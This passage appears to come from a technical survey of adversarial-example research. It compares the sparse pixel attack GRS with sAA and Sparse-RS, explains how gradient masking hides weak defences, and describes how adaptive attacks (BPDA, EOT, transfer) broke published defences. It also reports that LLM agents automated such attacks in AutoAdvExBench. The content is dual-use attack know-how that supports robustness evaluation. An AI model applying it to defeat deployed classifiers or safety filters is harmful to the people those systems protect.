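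A simplified model shows why the acceptance rule matters. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, each lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack needs ten of them among its 20 changed pixels. If the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels help, an attack that accepts every proposal has at most about a one in 70 million chance of succeeding at each step. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because it never loses a helpful pixel it has found. Finding the first takes about 20 steps, and finding the tenth takes about 45 steps after the ninth.

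Sparse-RS gets this benefit but wastes many queries when the gradient could have pointed to good pixels. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack that the paper proposes, uses the gradient for proposals and the true loss for acceptance. It follows five rules:

1. Accept a swap only if it lowers the margin.
2. Choose new pixels at random, with slightly better odds for those that the gradient ranks highly.
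3. Choose pixels to restore at random, with much better odds for those that seem to contribute least.
4. Set each colour value of a new pixel to 0 or 1, whichever should lower the margin according to the sign of its slope.
5. Don't propose the same pixel again until the search has accepted a swap.

For rule 2, GRS predicts how much the margin would fall if each pixel took its best extreme colour. It rescales these predictions to mean 0 and variance 1, then picks each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's rescaled prediction. A higher temperature T makes the search follow the ranking more loosely. Rule 3 uses the same formula with the predicted effect on the margin of restoring a pixel. T is 4 for adding pixels and 1 for restoring them.

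The four-value example shows the effect of T. Suppose k = 1 and the search has set the third value to 0, which lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.7. It now has to replace this change with another.

| Value to change | Predicted drop in margin | Chance at T = 4 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance in Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 42% | 65% | 33% |
| Second | 1.0 | 35% | 29% | 33% |
| Fourth | 0 | 23% | 6% | 33% |

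Only the first value can flip the label, and only if it goes to 0. GRS always picks the right direction here, so its next step has a 42% chance of success. Sparse-RS also has to guess the direction, so its chance is about 17%.

### Evidence for the rules

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* stopped searches on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks partway through and compared the gradient's predictions with the actual effects of changing each pixel. For adding a pixel, the correlation was at best 0.28 and was negative on some networks. This supports rule 1, as does the finding that GRS left 9 to 29 percentage points more images unbroken when it accepted every proposal.

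The ranking of new pixels was least reliable at the top. On two robust ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 each, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. A search at T = 1 keeps returning to such pixels. On the images used to tune GRS, two robust networks kept 13.0% and 11.0% accuracy at T = 1, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at T = 4.

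The gradient predicted the effect of restoring a pixel much better than the effect of adding one. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding. This is why rule 3 follows the ranking more closely than rule 2.

The evidence for rule 4 is more modest. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the colour chosen from the signs was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, while a random guess would be right in 12.5%. On ImageNet, it was the best in 15% to 23% of cases. Without rule 5, GRS would often propose the same few pixels again, because the gradient stays the same until the search accepts a swap.

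### GRS against sAA

The main tests covered 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, with budgets of 5 to 20 pixels, and 5 ImageNet networks, with a budget of 50 pixels. GRS ran for 10,000 steps, which uses 3 units per image. It was stronger than sAA or within one percentage point of it on 17 of the 18 settings. By McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two attacks breaks, GRS was significantly stronger on 8 settings and weaker on one. The table shows robust accuracy on six of the settings, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

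| Network and budget | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, k = 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT, k = 20 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained PreAct ResNet-18, k = 20 | 9.4% | 15.7% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, k = 20 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
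| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50, k = 50 | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12, k = 50 | 30.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

These tests used different images from those used to choose GRS's settings, but three of the settings were chosen by comparing nine variants on two of the ImageNet networks. On new images, these three settings improved the attack by 2.3 and 2.8 points on those two networks and by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three, so part of the gain may be specific to the networks used for tuning.

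GRS also beat most of the older attacks easily. On the nine RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, PGD₀ left the networks with 15% to 30% accuracy, σ-zero with 19% to 37%, and sAA with 5% to 14%. *GreedyPixel*, an attack that handles pixels one at a time in an order set at the start, left 48% to 69%. The pixel budget put σ-zero and GreedyPixel at a disadvantage, because σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values rather than pixels, and the test allowed GreedyPixel to change only the first k pixels on its list. σ-zero did much better on ImageNet, where it matched GRS on two of the five networks.

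### sTRADES: when the gradient misleads

Testing the sTRADES network with a single attack can greatly overestimate its robustness. Without an attack, the network labels 89.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With 20 changed pixels, sPGD alone leaves its accuracy at 80% or higher, but Sparse-RS reduces it to 61.4%. Adding both versions of sPGD to Sparse-RS, as sAA does, lowers it by only another 0.1 percentage points.

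This network had learned to resist sPGD in particular, since its adversarial training used that attack. Zhong and Liu call the result gradient masking and attribute it to the shape of the pixel budget, because returning to the permitted set often takes sPGD far from the direction of the gradient. But the gradient itself was also misleading. The next table compares sTRADES with the ImageNet network XCiT-S12, a transformer on which sPGD beats Sparse-RS. The measurements come from a search similar to GRS and were taken before step 1,000 unless marked otherwise.

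| Measurement | sTRADES | XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, predicted and actual benefit of adding a pixel | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Rank correlation, predicted and actual cost of restoring a pixel | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| How often the gradient's colour is the best of eight | 11% | 23% |
| Swaps accepted relative to random ones, before step 100 | 0.6 times | 4.3 times |
| Swaps accepted relative to random ones, before step 1,000 | 0.8 times | 1.6 times |

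On sTRADES, GRS left accuracy 3.4 points lower than Sparse-RS did, even though every measurement suggests that random proposals should do at least as well as gradient-based ones. Of the 2,000 test images, GRS broke 100 that sAA missed and sAA broke 33 that GRS missed, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gradient does contribute to this result. An earlier version of GRS also left 58.0%, but this rose to 59.1% when it chose pixels uniformly at random, 60.3% when it chose colours at random, and 61.8% when it did not use the gradient at all. Rule 5 matters too, since GRS without it left 62.0%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lists the discrepancy as an open point. One possible explanation is that the gradient becomes more useful after the first 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, which are the only steps the measurements cover.

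The true robust accuracy of sTRADES is probably even lower. It drops to 56.3% if we count every image that either sAA or GRS breaks, and the earlier version of GRS alone reduced it to 55.3% when run for 23,000 steps.

### XCiT: when the gradient helps

Sparse-RS overestimates robustness on XCiT-S12. With k = 50, the network keeps 40.3% accuracy under Sparse-RS, compared with 30.5% under projected sPGD and 26.4% under GRS. The network's input has 50,176 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so random search takes much longer to find the useful pixels.

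The gap between projected sPGD and Sparse-RS widens as the budget grows. With 20 pixels, sPGD leaves 48.0% and Sparse-RS 51.2%, and with 100 pixels they leave 15.9% and 34.0%. Zhong and Liu found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where Sparse-RS had an advantage only on an ℓ∞-trained network and with small budgets, apparently because there were fewer combinations to search. GRS is the strongest single attack on XCiT at all three budgets, though with 100 pixels it leads sPGD by only 1.3 points.

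The gradient is good enough for choosing candidate swaps on this network, but many of those swaps still make the attack worse. If GRS accepted every one, the network would keep 43.7% accuracy instead of 26.4%.

### Where GRS falls short

GRS was significantly weaker than sAA on the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 in the results table, where sAA broke 50 images that GRS missed and GRS broke 15 that sAA missed. Even with extra computation, at 23,000 steps, the earlier version of GRS left 5.6% accuracy on this network, compared with 4.7% for sAA. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, GRS left 0.9% accuracy and sAA left 0.3%. With 50 pixels, GRS did worse than sAA in one of three runs with different random seeds.

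Across all the CIFAR-10 configurations, GRS broke 455 images that sAA didn't, and sAA broke 263 that GRS didn't, so running both gives a tighter upper bound than running either alone.

GRS also needs a backward pass at every step, so it can't attack a model that returns only scores. Sparse-RS remains the better choice for those models.

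## Why an attack can fail on a model that is not robust

GRS and sAA each missed hundreds of images that the other broke, and an evaluator who ran only one of them would have counted those images as robust. Anyone who concludes from a failed attack that a model is robust is assuming that:

- the attack searched the changes that the threat model allows
- it ran until more effort stopped helping
- a higher value of its loss brings the image closer to a successful attack
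- the gradients or scores it followed were informative
- it attacked the whole system, including any steps before or after the network.

Published evaluations have often violated these five conditions. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and found violations of all five. An attack that meets every condition can still miss adversarial examples.

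### The wrong changes, or too few steps

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors reported accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget, but two of their attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, minimised the ℓ2 norm. Such an attack can miss adversarial examples that are within the budget. In the four-value example, the successful change with the smallest ℓ2 norm moves one value by 0.257, which exceeds a budget of ε = 0.22, but moving three values by slightly more than 0.2 would succeed within that budget. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expected accuracy to be much higher under the ℓ2 attacks than under the ℓ∞ ones. The accuracies were often within a few points of each other, which suggested that something was wrong with the ℓ∞ attacks too.

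Ensemble Diversity, another of the defences, trains several networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes and averages their outputs. Its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using PGD and similar attacks with ten steps of ε/10. Ten such steps cannot cross the whole permitted region, and that may be why BIM, which starts at the original image, beat PGD in the inventors' results. The table shows the results after Tramèr and colleagues made the attack more thorough.

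| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps from each of three starts | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from the attack's settings. The original evaluation included many attacks, but BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM are so similar that when one fails, the others probably will too.

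### The wrong objective

Some defences reject images that look suspicious, so a successful attack has to produce a wrong label and avoid rejection. The Odds are Odd proposes a defence that adds noise to each image and rejects the image if the logits shift too much. The paper reports that this defence detected 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255.

A detector that adds noise to an image and checks how the logits change can easily catch standard attacks. PGD pushes the wrong class's logit as high as it can, which makes the model unusually confident. Carlini-Wagner stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label back. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched that image's. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images, or 10% in a version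 that used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them, though it still rejected some unaltered images.

An attack's loss can also be a poor fit for a defence that doesn't reject images. *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy* proposes a defence that gives each class a fixed centre and picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features. PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%. The largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200, which could have saturated the loss, but dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only to 18%. An attack that minimised the distance from the image's features to each wrong centre in turn lowered it to less than 0.5%.

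An attack can sometimes succeed even when its loss is poorly matched to the defense. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this did not match the majority vote, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

### Attacking only part of the system

The robust sparse Fourier transform defends against attacks that change a few pixels. It compresses the image, reconstructs it and passes the result to a classifier. Its inventors built adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then checked whether they still worked after compression. They reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels. That result was implausible because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit.

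Every step of the compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues could run Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack on the compression and the classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier, about the same as for an undefended network.

Mixup Inference blends the input with other images and averages the resulting logits. Its inventors attacked the full system by averaging the finished adversarial examples from several PGD runs, each of which worked poorly, and accuracy stayed at about 57%. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network keeps under attack without the defence.

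### Gradients that mislead

Gradient masking can be an accident of training, or it can follow from how someone designed the defence. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner call the second kind obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or an unstable calculation.
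- Stochastic gradients change from one measurement to the next because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a long chain of calculations. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it reaches the image.

k-WTA shatters gradients on purpose. Changing an image by less than 0.1% can alter which outputs are among the k largest, and the margin then jumps. The gradient describes a tiny plateau and gives no information about the jumps around it. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 random points around the image. After 100 steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% for a network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. Adding k-WTA had therefore ruined a network that would have been fairly robust without it.

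A defence based on error-correcting codes had the same problem by accident. Its code took exponentials and then logarithms, which should have cancelled out, but rounding errors made the gradients unstable. Removing these steps and switching to the margin loss reduced accuracy under attack from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points reduced it to below 5%.

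### Replacing the broken step: BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the usual remedy for shattered gradients. The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a smooth approximation. If the step barely alters the image, as with JPEG compression or noise removal, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input.

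Suppose again that a defender rounds each value in the four-value example to the nearest 0.1. PGD gets a zero gradient, so it does nothing. BPDA treats the slope of the rounding as 1 and recovers the classifier's own gradient, w = (3, −2, 1, 0). With ε = 0.26, a single sign step changes the first three values to 0.24, 0.76 and 0.24. The defence rounds them to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, which makes the margin −0.6 and the label wrong.

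BPDA uses an approximate gradient, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The forward pass also has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack worked much less well or not at all.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 was 50%, or 80% with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The network had trained against a weak attack that used the encoded values, and it did not learn to resist a strong one.

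BPDA also gets around vanishing gradients. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier and dismissed attacks on the full system because the gradient would vanish in the long clean-up process. Athalye and colleagues replaced the whole process with the identity function on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

Another way to attack a model with a long clean-up step is to search only among images that the clean-up would not change. This worked in principle against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative model can produce. Some of the images the generative model can produce are adversarial examples, so a perfect clean-up would not change them. The real clean-up is imperfect and did change them. BPDA then succeeded on only 45% of images.

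### Averaging over randomness: EOT

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles stochastic gradients. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient under many random draws of the defence and uses the average to update the input.

For example, suppose the slope for one pixel comes out as 11 or −9 with equal probability. The average slope is 1, so the pixel should move up, but a single measurement has the right sign only half the time. The average of 100 measurements has the right sign about 82% of the time.

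Sometimes an attack needs to average only a few random draws to overcome a defense's randomness. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of a network, and its inventors had tested it only with an attack that takes one gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each of many steps, fixed a numerically unstable division, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

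The attack also needs to draw new random transformations at each step. The paper that introduced random resizing and padding tested an attack that averaged over a small, fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The resulting changes to the images worked for those resizings but not for others. The paper called an attack over many more of them "computationally impossible". EOT with new draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was run.

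EOT can't fix a bad objective. *The Odds are Odd* combined EOT with PGD, but most of the attacks still failed because PGD kept producing images that the model classified with too much confidence.

### Nine defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020

Attacks designed for a particular defence, such as those above, are called adaptive attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that had just appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The papers on all nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held.

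Two years later, nearly all new defences included some kind of adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen of the defences they chose, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, without needing new techniques. Many of the inventors had reused an adaptive attack designed against an older defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their results don't mean that every defence from those years would fail. In particular, they did not try to break plain adversarial training.

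In response to this history, Croce and colleagues restricted which models may enter their leaderboard, RobustBench. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, that make random choices, or that run an optimisation loop on each input. These rules closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. They may exclude a defence that works, but Croce and colleagues preferred that to listing models that no standard attack can test reliably.

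*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still reports a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It describes adversarial training as an exception, but one that scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another.

### A recent case: Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble everything everywhere. They reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255, close to or above the best known results, without adversarial training. The defence has three parts:

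1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and feeds them all to one network.
2. It attaches a small classifier to several of the network's layers, so each of these layers produces its own logits.
3. It combines the logits with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores across the layers. The final score for a class is its third-highest value.

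Two results gave reason to take the claim of robustness seriously. The model's accuracy stayed high under AutoAttack. Also, when an attack with no limit on perturbation size changed a blank image until the model classified it as a cat, the image had features that people recognise as a cat's. This often happens with robust models, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found severe gradient masking in that defense. A plot of the loss around an image showed a surface covered in spikes. Fixing the random choices removed most of the spikes, and averaging over many draws also smoothed the surface.

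CrossMax also hindered the attack, because each class's final score depends on at most four logits, and which four can change whenever the ranking does. A gradient through CrossMax therefore reflects little of what the layers compute. Zhang and colleagues used a transfer attack in which they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked this almost identical surrogate, and tried the resulting images on the real defence.

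The table shows the accuracy after each addition to the attack. The figures are averages of ten runs on 100 images, with standard deviations of about 2 to 4 points.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
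| Adding a margin-based loss, more steps and more draws | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The 72% in the original paper came from a larger model that its inventors had not released, so the fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is between 62% and 11%. AutoAttack was also a poor choice for this defence, which uses random noise and so would not qualify for RobustBench. Even plain PGD was a more effective attack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the noise.

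Zhang and colleagues also made a mistake in the first version of their attack. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. Some changes were therefore ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort found the error, and for the corrected version Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program. Such a check is necessary because an attack that exceeds the budget does not refute a claim of robustness within it.

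### Why black-box attacks fail too

Black-box attacks can help reveal gradient masking, but most of them depend on the model's scores, which a defence can also make uninformative.

Noise affects both kinds of score-based attack. Suppose that the true margin is 1.2 and the defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each answer. After 100 queries that leave the true margin unchanged, the lowest margin Square has recorded is likely to be about 0.45 because of the noise alone. If the next change lowers the true margin to 0.6, Square will probably reject it. For SPSA with δ = 0.01, the noise in each slope estimate has a standard deviation of about 21, while the steepest slope in the four-value example is 3. Averaging about 50 estimates, which takes 100 queries, reduces the noise to the size of that slope.

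*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) ran AutoAttack on face classifiers whose defences protect the privacy of training photos. With one defence, MID, Square left 88.8% accuracy at ε = 0.031, while APGD with cross-entropy left 0.9%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but its other results point to randomness. At a much smaller ε of 0.00001, each of the four attacks left 72% to 73% accuracy on a second set of faces, while the four together left 57%. Without the defence, the attacks' results were almost identical. If MID's answers vary between queries, each attack gives an image another chance to be mislabelled by luck.

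Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding the scores very finely removes the gradient but hardly affects an attack that compares scores at nearby points. Coarse rounding stops such an attack, as in the deliberately useless defence that rounds probabilities to 0 or 1.

A defence can send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose it outputs a margin of 2 − m whenever the true margin m is between 0 and 2. The labels stay the same, but an attack that lowers the output margin from 0.8 raises the true margin from 1.2. This protects only against attackers who don't know the rule, because anyone who knows it can reverse it.

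Sometimes an attack fails because it uses too few queries. Croce and colleagues found that Square reduced a k-WTA network's accuracy to 18.5%, more than ten points lower than AutoAttack's gradient attacks did. Running Square from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

### Warning signs and what they can show

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

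- A one-step attack beats a many-step one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no budget limit doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The test with an unlimited budget is the easiest to interpret. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can be right at most 10% of the time. The paper that introduced the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. It cited the fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy so far above 10% proved that the attack was failing. An attack that passes this test can still be weak at small budgets, as *Ensemble everything everywhere* showed.

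Torp and colleagues give an unusually clear example of two other signs. The table shows the accuracy of a face classifier defended by NegLS, which suppresses the gradients that privacy attacks rely on.

| ε | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 82.8% | 76.9% | 88.2% |
| 0.0025 | 78.4% | 4.8% | 77.4% |
| 0.031 | 78.2% | 0% | 0.4% |

Between the last two rows, the budget grows twelvefold, but the accuracy under cross-entropy barely changes. At the largest budget, accuracy is also 78 points lower under Square than under the cross-entropy attack. An evaluator could tell from either result that the 78.2% is meaningless. The targeted attack also uses the model's gradients, so the gradients are usable and the problem lies in the loss or the choice of target.

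Agreement between attacks is much weaker evidence than disagreement, as the SPSA and PGD results on the Feature Scatter network showed. But disagreement helps only if researchers act on it. The thermometer encoding paper reported its defence as robust even though a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the white-box attack.

Running an attack for more steps can show that an earlier run stopped too soon, as happened with the Ensemble Diversity defense. If the extra steps don't improve the result, the attack may still have missed the best adversarial example, since an attack with a zero gradient makes no progress however long it runs.

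Random sampling can also make a model look less robust than it is. On one of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier for MNIST, trying a few thousand random changes per image brought accuracy below 50%. Tramèr and colleagues then noticed that the model mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time because its answers were so variable, so the random changes had mostly given it more chances to make a mistake.

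Checking for the five signs catches many failures, but a defence that shows none of them may still not be robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network. The original paper had warned that the signs might not cover every case.

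Another check, proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues, tests the attack instead of the model. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that can't find these planted examples is too weak. The original attack on Ensemble everything everywhere found them for only 60% of images. A perfect score would have been encouraging but not conclusive, because adversarial examples in the unmodified network might be harder to find.

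In 2022, Maura Pintor and colleagues proposed a set of automatic indicators of attack failure. One of them, silent success, detects when an attack reaches an adversarial example but returns a later image that the model labels correctly. The evaluator can fix this by saving the first adversarial example the attack finds, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they attacked the error-correcting defence. The indicator detects only this fault in how the attack reports its results, so it misses attacks that never reach an adversarial example.

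Software can also run such checks before an evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models for gradient masking, using a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between white-box and black-box results. This threshold would flag NegLS, but a gap test alone would miss Feature Scatter.

### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could automate such attacks. They collected 51 working implementations of defences from research papers and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course on breaking defences. Most of the published code they tried did not run, even after hours of work.

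For each defence, an AI agent can use the code and a working version of the classifier to alter 1,000 images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its original value. This is easier than reaching the near-zero accuracies above, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that a successful attack doesn't always mean the defence is definitively broken, since some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

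General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations this agent got through each stage when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the paper.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Make the whole calculation differentiable | 22 |
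| Carry out a useful FGSM step | 13 |
| Break the defence with an iterative attack | 11 |

The agent failed on more defences at the first stage than at any other, even though that stage required no knowledge of adversarial examples. Old software was a particular problem, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine learning toolkit. Its later failures resembled human ones. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that only added up the pixel values. BPDA needs an approximation that behaves like the original step, and this one didn't. The agent never worked out how to fix obfuscated gradients.

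The final version of Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models did almost equally well on the simplified defences, at 79% and 75%, so success on those does little to predict success on real research code. Several agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

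These figures come from models released by mid-2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any defence should, at a minimum, be tested with this kind of automated research.

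## Comparing attacks at equal cost and equal access

One attack may cause a model to misclassify more images than another because it searches better, or because it had a larger perturbation budget, more queries or more access to the model. To compare two search methods fairly, a researcher has to run them on the same images and models, under the same norm and budget, with the same access and the same limit on computation. Results also depend on the code, because two programs with the same attack name can behave differently.

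### Equal images and equal budgets

Even for one attack and one network, the success rate depends heavily on the images. OnePixel changed AllConv's label on 68.7% of the Kaggle images but on only 22.6% of the standard CIFAR-10 ones. Many studies attack an arbitrary subset of a dataset, which later researchers can't reconstruct unless the paper lists the images. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for gradient attacks, stores a SHA-512 hash of each image, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Other researchers can then confirm that they are attacking the same images without the benchmark having to redistribute them.

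The budget has to apply to each image separately. Some sparse attacks use a generator, a neural network that produces the changes directly, and researchers usually report the number of pixels these attacks change as an average over the dataset. Suppose such an attack fools the classifier on ten images, changing 5 pixels in nine of them and 55 in the tenth. The average is 10 pixels, so the attack appears to succeed on all ten images with a budget of 10. Under a strict budget of 10 pixels per image, it succeeds on nine. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) counts a success only if the change to that image stays within the budget.

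A single shared budget can still favour one kind of attack. Zheng and colleagues found that transfer attacks that try to make semantically meaningful changes generally need a larger budget to do well, so a comparison at a small budget would rank them lower than a comparison at a large one.

### What counts as a query

AttackBench counts each forward pass and each backward pass through the model as one query. It allows 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Studies of sparse attacks, including *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, count a backward pass as two forward passes. The table shows the totals for several runs under each convention. The FMN and FAB figures come from AttackBench's ℓ1 tests on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and the sAA figure is for an image that none of its three attacks breaks.

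| Run | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost if a backward pass is 1 | Cost if a backward pass is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| FAB | 361 | 1,620 | 1,981 | 3,601 |
| Sparse-RS, 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| GRS, 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| sAA, 10,000 steps per attack | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |

FAB and FMN use almost the same amount of computation by AttackBench's count, but FAB uses 20% more by the other count. To match GRS's computation, Sparse-RS would need 20,000 queries under one count and 30,000 under the other.

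The amount of computation in a backward pass, relative to a forward pass, depends on the program. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for the network's weights as well as for each layer's inputs. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients, so if the software skips them, its backward pass can take closer to the same amount of arithmetic as a forward pass. Counting whole passes can also overstate the computation. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reuses results from the previous step and updates only the parts of a layer's output that have changed enough. Such a pass does only a fraction of the usual work, so it is better measured as a share of a full run's computation.

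Measuring running time avoids the choice of unit, but the result depends on how efficient the code is. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* timed GRS at 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three attacks in sAA took 527 to 699 seconds when each ran on every image. GRS was therefore 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast, although sAA uses only 2.3 times as many units. Most of the discrepancy comes from the official Sparse-RS program, which took 277 to 423 seconds although it uses the fewest units.

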